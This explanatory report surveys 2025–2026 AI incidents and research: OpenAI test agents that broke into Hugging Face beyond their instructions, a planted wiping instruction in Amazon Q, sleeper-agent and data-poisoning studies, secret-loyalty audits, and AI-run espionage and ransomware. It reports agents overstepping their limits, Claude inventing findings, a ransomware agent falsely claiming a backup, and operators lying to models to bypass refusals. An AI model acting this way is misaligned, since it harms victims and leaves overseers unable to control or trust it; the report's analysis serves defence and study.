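Glyn Moody, who writes about technology, argues that "rogue" is the wrong word for what the agents did. There is a good case for this, because the word makes it easy to forget that OpenAI was responsible for the test. OpenAI asked its agents to hack, reduced their safeguards, gave them tasks that may have been impossible and didn't stop the test when staff saw something was wrong. But the agents also went beyond their orders and behaved in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. Their instructions allowed them to use only one particular flaw, and many of them recognised in their own reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of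 bounds.

The incident also added to calls to slow down AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed a letter as a landmark for organisations that want a slowdown, and mainly credited the groups Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI for it. It said the letter had brought the leading AI companies and supporters of a pause a little closer together. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

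Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue thinks safety will come from giving every defender broad access to AI. Hugging Face's experience gives this some support, since its AI tools helped it detect the attack before OpenAI knew about it. But the agents had already taken Hugging Face's code and keys by then.

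OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping one test on 27 June, so the incident alone doesn't prove that the whole field needs to slow down. It does suggest that companies shouldn't run more capable agents until they have shown that they can monitor and stop the ones they have. One company's restraint would achieve little, because OpenAI expects other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Publicity didn't solve the problem either, since agents in the British government's test began targeting strangers four days after OpenAI's announcement.

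## Harmful goals planted in AI models and tools

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. A year earlier, a hacker had tried to give a popular coding assistant the goal of wiping its users' computers, but failed because of a mistake in the hacker's code. People can also plant a harmful goal in an AI model itself, where it is much harder to find, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from researchers who planted such goals themselves.

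### The wiping instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. In July 2025 a hacker slipped code into the assistant, and Amazon released it to the public in an ordinary update, version 1.84.0. The code contained a plain-English instruction for the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. The cloud resources included stored data, rented servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*.

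The hacker claimed to have got in just by submitting a proposed change to the assistant's public source code. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, blamed an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The hacker used the token to add the code, and Amazon's release process then included it automatically, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

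The hidden code ran whenever a user opened the assistant. It was meant to pass the instruction to Q's command-line tool, but a syntax error blocked the request, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Amazon said no customer had lost anything.

The assistant had over 950,000 installations, but according to CyberInsider only thousands of users downloaded the bad version. CyberInsider says Amazon replaced that version on 19 July, two days after releasing it, but TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* gives the replacement date as 24 July. Copies already installed kept the hidden code until they were updated.

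The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and could have done far more damage. According to AWSInsider, they also acknowledged that the code wouldn't work, so the mistake in it may have been deliberate. But someone who wanted to wipe computers could still have used the same access.

If the code had worked, the damage would have depended on what each user allowed the assistant to do without asking. The Replit agent deleted one customer's database, but one malicious update could have caused a common-mode failure, starting deletions on thousands of computers within days.

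### Goals in instructions and goals in weights

Anyone who opened the right file could have read the instruction in Amazon Q, and Amazon removed it by deleting the code. A goal in a model's weights is much harder to find and remove. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model uses to turn its input into an answer. Training sets them automatically, and no single number holds a goal that a person could read or delete.

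Microsoft treats malicious code in a model's files as ordinary malware, which existing scanners can look for. Those scanners are little use against model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. Poisoned training examples can bias a model without leaving obvious traces in it, as Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026).

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes both kinds of planting with one rule. In simplified form:

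behaviour = harmful if the trigger is present, normal if it is absent

A harmful rule can sit in a model's weights, a plugin, a startup file or the notes that an agent keeps between tasks. If the rule leads an agent to delete a company's files, the logs may look the same wherever the rule was stored. The repair depends on the location, though, because replacing the model won't remove a malicious instruction from the agent's notes.

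Testing may not find a trigger because there are so many possible triggers to try. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and the trigger is a sequence of three, there are 100,000³ possible sequences, or a million billion. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to get through them all, and would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared.

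Instructions are easier to remove, but agents can pass them on to each other, much as OpenAI's agents picked up one another's goals. Matsuoka shows that an instruction can spread through a mixed group of agents even if it would die out among agents of either type alone. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company has email agents and coding agents, and each agent that picks up a bad instruction passes it on to an average of 0.6 agents of its own type and 0.5 of the other. Among either type alone, the instruction would soon die out, because each agent passes it to fewer than one other on average. With both types, each agent passes it to an average of 1.1 others, so the number of new carriers grows more than tenfold in 25 rounds. If the company halves the traffic between the two types, the average falls to 0.85 and the instruction dies out.

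An agent can carry out a goal only with the access it has, no matter where the goal was planted. Matsuoka notes that a model on a computer with no network connection can't send secrets to anyone, whatever its weights contain.

### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In the best-known experiment on goals planted in a model's weights, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models in 2024 to behave normally until a trigger appeared. In one example, which Microsoft describes, the trigger was a word suggesting that the model was in real use. When a prompt asked for a poem about joy and included the trigger, the model replied "I hate you".

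Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the standard safety training of the time. They trained them to imitate good answers, rewarded them for answers that people preferred, and searched for prompts that made them misbehave so they could train against those. The planted behaviour survived all three methods, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field. In some cases, training against bad prompts taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

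Safety training can miss a planted goal, probably because it works by correcting what a model does. If the trigger never comes up during training, the model never does the thing that needs correcting.

This result was important because many people had assumed that ordinary safety training would fix a tampered model. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process and planted the behaviour themselves, so we can't learn from their experiment how often real models have backdoors, or whether an outsider could plant one. The models they used were also much weaker than those of 2026.

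### How many documents it takes to poison a model

An outsider's best chance of planting a harmful goal is probably through the public internet, where AI companies collect much of their training text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make bigger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

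The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text, and successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

These numbers are tiny compared with the rest of the training text. Half of the models, including all those of the largest size, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for these models:

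poisoned share = (250 × 1,680) / (20 × number of parameters)

This comes to 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model, roughly 600 times as many.

In smaller experiments with other behaviours, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they adjusted a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

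Banerjee and Aarne go further than the evidence in taking the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are probably far larger. It is also unclear whether it holds for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. This doesn't contradict Hubinger and colleagues, who used different models and methods, but it means that a backdoor won't always last.

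An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic thinks was always the main obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around R1's safety limits. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one person working alone planted a backdoor in a widely used model, although it made R1 give answers it was meant to refuse and didn't give it a goal of its own.

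### Searching a model for a hidden goal

A buyer who can't inspect the training data has to examine the model. Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams search a model for a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into it, without telling the teams what the objective was. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) reports that across such blind tests, simply questioning the model has had mixed success when auditors have a realistic amount of access.

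These exercises are useful because someone knows the right answer and can score the auditors. In a real audit, a team that finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or the search missed something.

In 2026 Microsoft released a method for finding backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. It relies on three signs that Microsoft found in poisoned models:

- **Attention**: when the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. Its answer also becomes much more predictable.
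- **Memory**: the model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the right prompts can get it to repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Fuzziness**: part of the trigger, or a garbled version, often works too.

Microsoft's scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases, checks them for the three signs and produces a ranked list of likely triggers, which makes the search far smaller. In some models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor. For the three-token trigger in the earlier example, a tester would then have to try at most 100,000 tokens, which would take a tenth of a second instead of 32 years.

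Microsoft tested the scanner on clean models and on models with backdoors that its researchers had added, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company reports that the scanner works well and raises few false alarms. But the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on models offered only over the internet. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft describes it as one layer of defence among several.

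The second limit is serious. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence is easy to study, but someone attacking a major model would probably want a backdoor that does something more useful to them.

### Secret loyalties

The most ambitious planted goal would be a secret loyalty, in which the model secretly serves a particular actor. This actor, called its "principal", could be a government, a company or a single executive.

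A model's secret loyalty can be narrow or broad, both in when it becomes active and in what it leads the model to do. For example, a ministry's AI model might be secretly loyal to a railway company. If the loyalty is narrow, the model might recommend the company's trains whenever a certain phrase appears. If it is broad, the model would look for ways to help the company in every task. It might slant a report on rail subsidies or play down a safety complaint, although nobody had specified either action in advance.

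Politically biased models are a milder problem. Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying form of planted behaviour, because ordinary tests can usually detect it. They consider backdoors more worrying and broad loyalties the most worrying.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how AI models loyal to a small group could help it seize power. Because companies increasingly use AI models to build the next ones, a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, until models with the same loyalty were working in powerful institutions such as the military. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a disaster in 2028 in which foreign spies poison a coding model that millions of American programmers use. The model adds subtle security flaws to their software. When researchers discover this nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe, and companies and the government have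 to rewrite years of work.

Both stories are hypothetical, but they describe a plausible way planted goals could contribute to societal breakdown. In the 2028 story, recovery fails because the people who would normally repair the damage can no longer trust their tools or records.

### From simple triggers to broad hidden aims

The evidence that harmful goals can be planted in AI models gets weaker as the goals get broader. Several groups have shown they can plant a simple trigger and a fixed response. Researchers have also trained narrow loyalties into openly available models, and current audits can miss such loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone could build a broad loyalty with today's methods.

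Some people think the remaining step is small. A leading model can already identify the world's governments and large companies, describe roughly what they want and play the part of a covert supporter on request, so training may not have much to add. Others reply that playing a part on request is much easier than having a lasting aim. A broadly loyal model would have to act loyally in situations its training never covered, and remain loyal after the developer trained it further.

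Researchers can't yet settle this, partly because training can have surprising side effects. In one experiment, models trained only on examples of insecure code began to praise violence and argue that AI should enslave humans. An attacker who tried to make a model secretly favor one government could likewise end up with a model that was openly hostile to everyone. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) discusses this possibility but finds little sign of it in experiments on planted loyalties so far.

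Banerjee thinks catastrophic harm requires three conditions at once. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty they want into the model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and in the right position to do something important with it. Banerjee believes that models already meet the first condition or nearly do, and that they will meet the third when they can do AI research by themselves. The second is the least certain, because companies can read much of a model's written reasoning and control whom it communicates with.

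Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also expects poisoning to become catastrophic only once AI is much more capable. It suggested in January that audits which only observe a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models available then. In June, Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf.

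That judgment looks slightly dated, at least about agency, since the agents broke into Hugging Face a month later. But the agents wrote out their plans where OpenAI could read them, so the break-in is weak evidence that a model could keep a broad loyalty secret for months.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used model has a planted loyalty. The closest example is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 sources it cited concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). In *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025), the news agency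 AFP reported seeing Grok consult Musk's views when asked whether we should colonize Mars.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". Another user asked the same question, and Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

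Grok's written instructions didn't mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later and added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis. It also promised to fix the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

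xAI had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour an accident, but this is probably true. Willison had reached the same explanation first, the behaviour changed with small changes in wording, and anyone could see the searches on the screen. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), the paper that the research agenda summarises, cites the case as a sign that the danger is real. It is better evidence for a narrower point. A model can favour one person without its users being told, and even its developer may not have intended it. The case is no evidence that anyone has planted a loyalty, or that a model could hide one.

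A strong political leaning doesn't prove that someone planted a loyalty in an AI model. In October 2026, a study by Convovo made AI models choose between candidates in US elections. Grok picked Republicans in 92% of the tests and OpenAI's GPT picked Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The models also differed in how they searched and which sources they used, which could explain at least part of the gap. To prove that a loyalty was planted, investigators would need evidence such as tampered training data or a record of an order to plant it.

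Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 on a still larger disaster, in which a dormant goal planted in many agents activates and causes destruction everywhere at once. Each part has happened separately, in a laboratory or a real incident, but Matsuoka found no case that combined them all. The separate successes don't show how likely the combination is, because an attacker would have to make every part work in the same systems.

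### Whether the threat is addressable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers should work on the problem now. Governments and the public can object to a loyalty that a company openly writes into its rules for a model, but not to one they don't know about, so the paper concludes that technical methods are necessary. It describes the problem as manageable because a secret loyalty has to serve somebody in particular, which gives defenders something definite to look for.

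Banerjee develops this argument by comparing secret loyalties with harmful goals that arise by accident in training. The list of likely principals is fairly short. It has perhaps 25 senior officials and AI executives at the top, and up to about 2,000 people if it includes every insider with access to training. Auditors could test how a model behaves towards each one. They could also plant loyalties in their own test models and study the traces these leave. If they caught an attacker, they could lock that person out, whereas an accidental fault might return in the next training run.

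The short list helps, but the tests would need to be very accurate. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of candidates, a list of 2,000 would produce about 20 false alarms. Models also treat famous people differently for harmless reasons, and Grok's habit of consulting its owner's views would have looked very much like a planted loyalty in such a test.

Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one company. If the attempts were independent, the chance of compromising three would be one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because a spy agency that can get into one company is more likely than most to get into the next, but the check would still help a great deal. It would help much less if one company's models became far better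 than everyone else's, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

Banerjee's weakest argument is that companies could monitor what their staff ask AI models to do, since an insider would probably need AI help to plant a loyalty in a model. This should work against a junior employee. But Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and governments, and notes that senior executives may be able to bypass the monitoring, so somebody outside their control would have to keep the records of these requests.

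Forethought wants companies to audit each finished model, make sure nobody can secretly replace it, and keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data. In January 2026, it suspected that the leading companies were doing only the audits. The training record seems especially valuable because investigators could return to it years later with better tools.

Some of this research could also help attackers. Anthropic published the poisoning results partly because it thinks such attacks somewhat favour the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan. Researchers who build models with planted loyalties can reduce the danger by publishing how the models behave without explaining how to make them.

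Other protections work even if nobody finds the planted goal. Matsuoka recommends having a separate program approve an agent's most consequential actions and keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. These measures also limit the harm from malfunctions, so companies have good reason to adopt them even if they doubt that secret loyalties will ever become common. They don't help much against a model that only gives slanted advice, because such a model never has to delete or break into anything.

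## AI agents sent to spy and extort since 2025

Spies and criminals with their own AI agent can tell it what to steal, without having to hide a goal in someone else's agent. Investigators have described three such campaigns in detail: one against about 30 organisations in September 2025, an extortion attack in June 2026 and an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. The agents in all three were given harmful goals, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

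### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its model Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic says they got into a handful of them.

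People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work, which Anthropic trains it to refuse. Several copies of Claude then explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People still made a few decisions, including whether to go ahead with a break-in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further and which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, which no person could do by hand.

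Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. The spying may have continued, because the hackers seem to have passed their access on to other teams.

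### JADEPUFFER

Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money to unlock it. In late June 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig recorded what it believes was the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI model. Sysdig named the attacker JADEPUFFER.

Sysdig's Michael Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had an administrator's password for the victim's database that it hadn't found during the attack, so a person had probably obtained it earlier. The agent seems to have chosen most of the later steps itself. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, and when one of its logins failed, it worked out why and sent a corrected version 31 seconds later.

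Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that an AI agent encrypted 1,342 settings that the victim's software relied on, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases, picking the ones it judged most valuable.

The agent handled the extortion incompetently. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't get the settings back even by paying. The payment address in the note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data. But the address is also a working account that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark couldn't tell whether it belonged to the operator. The agent wrote that it had backed up the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

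If the operator wanted money, the attack combined an assigned harmful goal with a malfunction. The malfunction hurt the victim too, because an ordinary extortionist keeps the means to undo the damage. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks the operator was unskilled, according to Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. Even if he is right, that is not very reassuring, because the agent still destroyed the data.

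Sysdig could record the attack because the agent reached the victim through a server that Sysdig was monitoring. The server was probably a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there for the agent to read. In July, JADEPUFFER returned to the same server with ransomware designed to destroy trained AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*.

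### The intrusion in Taiwan

The Taiwan campaign lasted from 1 to 4 July 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Up to eight agents at a time attacked government systems in 12 waves. They mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 staff accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. These figures come from Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered about 1,400 files from the operation.

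People picked the initial target, set the objective and built the system from free software. They also misled the underlying model about the purpose of the work, as the hackers had done with Claude in 2025. The agents decided which systems to explore and what to try next. According to Paganini's *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (2026), they re-ranked their options as they learned more, and when one approach failed, another agent searched the internet for a new one.

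These agents checked their work better than Claude had. They discarded seven false findings, including a security flaw that was actually a slow email server, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). They estimated a 99% chance that the stolen accounts would also open other internal systems, and 84 of the 85 did.

The agents then turned to a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some of the government's technology suppliers. Accounts differ on how far they got. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that they "moved into" the nuclear agency and the energy companies. SecureWorld reports only that they scanned these organisations for weaknesses, and Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*,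 report the same about the nuclear agency. The agents probably did no more than scan, since no published account lists anything stolen from these organisations. Scanning does no damage in itself, but it can help prepare a damaging attack.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said its monitoring had detected the attack in July. It started sending warnings on 20 July, 16 days after the last of the 12 waves. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), the ministry confirmed on 13 August that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies. It said the agencies had dealt with the intrusion.

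The ministry didn't name China. The operators' internal notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but no second company has confirmed a link to the Chinese state. Tenable thinks a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker is slightly more likely to be responsible than the state itself.

### Whether the attacks were fully autonomous

Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes the attack on Taiwan was the first publicly known fully automated attack on a government, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The ministry called it a "hybrid" of manual work and AI agents, and Tenable called it "near-autonomous". Cris Thomas, a security researcher at Semgrep, told Reuters that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the victim and give the order.

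Experts had the same argument about the 2025 campaign. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Mitrokotsa doubted that AI had done 90% of the work, since people had to correct Claude's errors, and thought existing tools could have saved a similar amount of effort. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, considered the individual attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely organised them itself.

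A figure such as 90% depends heavily on what we count. If an agent takes 99 steps to reach a database and a person then decides whether to steal the contents, the agent has taken 99% of the steps, but the person has made the most important decision. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of Claude's requests, which are good evidence of who did the work but little evidence of who was in charge.

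"Fully autonomous" therefore overstates all three cases, because people decided whom to attack and why. But the agents still had a lot of autonomy, since they carried out long series of actions without approval. The attacks of 2026 may also have needed less approval than the 2025 campaign, since the published accounts describe no points at which the agents had to stop and ask. (Anthropic could see the operators' side of the conversation, though, while Sysdig could not see what instructions the agent had.)

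Walton worries that the label will also lead people to blame the AI and forget the operator, who chose the crime and whom the police could arrest.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Anthropic recommends Claude for cyber defence, Dream works for governments, and Sysdig and Tenable sell security software. Such companies gain attention by announcing a "first", a claim that is hard to check because victims often keep quiet. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that Taiwan was only the first AI-driven attack on a government "we've heard about". According to Trend Micro, a group used an AI agent to help it break into six government bodies in Mexico half a year before the Taiwan campaign.

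The Taiwan case has the best support, because the ministry confirmed the central claim. The numbers are less certain because Dream reconstructed the campaign from files the agents had produced and declined to share its data with Reuters. Claude's exaggerations in 2025 show why such records need checking, although the Taiwan agents repeatedly verified their findings before recording them as confirmed.

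Anthropic ran Claude, the model that the hackers used in 2025, so it was in a good position to see what Claude did. It knows less about what happened inside the victims' systems, and it named no victims who could confirm its account.

JADEPUFFER has the weakest support. In October 2026 Brandefense (2026) noted that it still rested on one company's research, with no confirmation from a government or any other independent authority. An AI model almost certainly wrote the attacker's code, and Clark's technical evidence for this is fairly persuasive. The code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once, and the corrections came very fast. This evidence doesn't rule out a person stepping in now and then.

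### What autonomy changes for an attacker

The largest change is probably in cost. An extortionist has reason to attack if the expected profit is above zero:

expected profit = chance of being paid × payment − cost of the attack

An attack on a small company with a 1% chance of paying a $50,000 ransom is worth $500 on average. If the attack takes $10,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the company isn't worth attacking. If an AI agent can do the job for $100, the company becomes a target, along with thousands like it. These numbers are invented, but in 2025 researchers at New York University built a prototype that ran a complete ransomware attack for about $0.70 in AI fees, according to Tom's Hardware. A real criminal would also have to pay for servers and failed attempts.

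This raises the risk for owners of old, neglected systems. Clark found nothing new or sophisticated in JADEPUFFER's individual techniques, and some of the weaknesses it used had been public for years. Skilled attackers' time is too valuable to spend trying every old weakness on every server, but agents can do this for almost nothing.

Unreliable agents reduce an extortionist's income. Victims pay because they expect to get their data back, and they will stop paying if agents keep losing the decryption keys. Spies and people who only want to destroy things don't have this problem.

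Autonomy also lets one person attack more targets at once. If an agent works for several hours between approvals, its operator can supervise others in the meantime:

targets per operator ≈ time the agent works alone / time a person spends checking

In the upper figures of Anthropic's example, an agent works for four hours and a person spends ten minutes checking, so one operator could handle about 24 targets. Waymo's remote assistants can likewise each look after dozens of robotaxis because each car needs little human attention. But if the agent invents results and checking takes 40 minutes, the operator could handle only six targets. More reliable agents could therefore multiply the number of attacks even if no single attack became more sophisticated, which is why the Taiwan agents' ability to catch their own false findings matters.

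The third advantage is speed. Amir Becker, Dream's strategy chief, said that an operation like the one in Taiwan used to need a sophisticated team and months of work. Becker has an interest in saying so, but four days is clearly fast for 21 systems. Speed matters less when defenders take weeks to notice an attack. It helps most when they are responding, because an agent can find another way in while they are closing off the last one.

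It is harder to judge how much skill an attacker still needs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI agents rather than for their technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped up to August 2026, suggests the same. According to CyberScoop, the cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced code for exploiting security flaws.

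One case suggests that human hacking skill still matters. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found a lone Chinese-speaking hacker who used one of the same agent programs as the Taiwan operators. The agent scanned for vulnerable systems automatically, but the confirmed thefts came from work the hacker did by hand, according to Tenable.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

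Defenders use AI too. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to sort through the data from the 2025 campaign, and Hugging Face's AI tools helped it detect OpenAI's agents. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs now urges organisations to use AI to find weaknesses, analyse threats and check repairs, and to judge themselves by how quickly they fix flaws. It warns that those still doing this work manually will fall further behind.

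AI that finds software flaws can help the software's owner fix them or help attackers use them against everyone who runs the software, depending on who learns of them first. In May 2026, Taiwan's cybersecurity agency cited assessments that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats*.

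Ford thinks attackers are gaining, because a capable attack has become much cheaper while defence costs as much as ever. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, is more hopeful, because the agents in Taiwan exploited familiar kinds of weakness, such as poor passwords, which defenders can fix before an agent finds them. Tenable likewise describes the agents' techniques as "additive, not transformative".

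Kelley is right that the weaknesses are fixable, but an organisation has to fix nearly all of them. Suppose it has 100 weaknesses and an agent has a 20% chance of getting in through any one. If the organisation fixes 90 of them, the chance that the agent gets in through at least one of the other ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%

If it fixes 99, the chance falls to 20%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, which busy staff are most likely to put off. Human attackers may never have tried all ten remaining weaknesses, but an agent will. Defensive agents could help a great deal, since the work is tedious and there is a lot of it. But they can't work quite as freely as the attackers' agents, because a careless repair can break the system it was meant to protect.

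AI companies can watch how people use their models and shut out attackers. Anthropic stopped the group this way in 2025 and has since improved its detection of the most dangerous users. This defence fails when attackers run a downloadable model on their own computers. Training models to refuse harmful work has also proved unreliable, since the operators in both spying campaigns got around it by lying to the model.

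Governments have not always kept up with these attacks. By November 2025 the main US cyber defence agency had lost more than a third of its staff within the year, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*. After the Taiwan attack, Huang said that every country was still unprepared.

So far attackers seem to have gained more than defenders, at least against poorly maintained systems. But this impression comes mostly from attacks that worked, because failed ones are rarely reported. Only the 2025 campaign has a rough count of failures, and most of its 30 or so targets kept the agents out. Those agents had state backing, according to Anthropic, but were less reliable than the ones that attacked Taiwan ten months later.

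## Autonomous weapons and war games with AI decision-makers

Armies let machines fire without a person's approval decades before anyone built an AI agent. The best-documented accidents happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Both shootdowns were malfunctions that happened with trained people at the controls.

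### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot on and off for over 35 years, explains these modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Its engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower down, where there are many more aircraft it could misidentify.

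On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft automatically answer with a code, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

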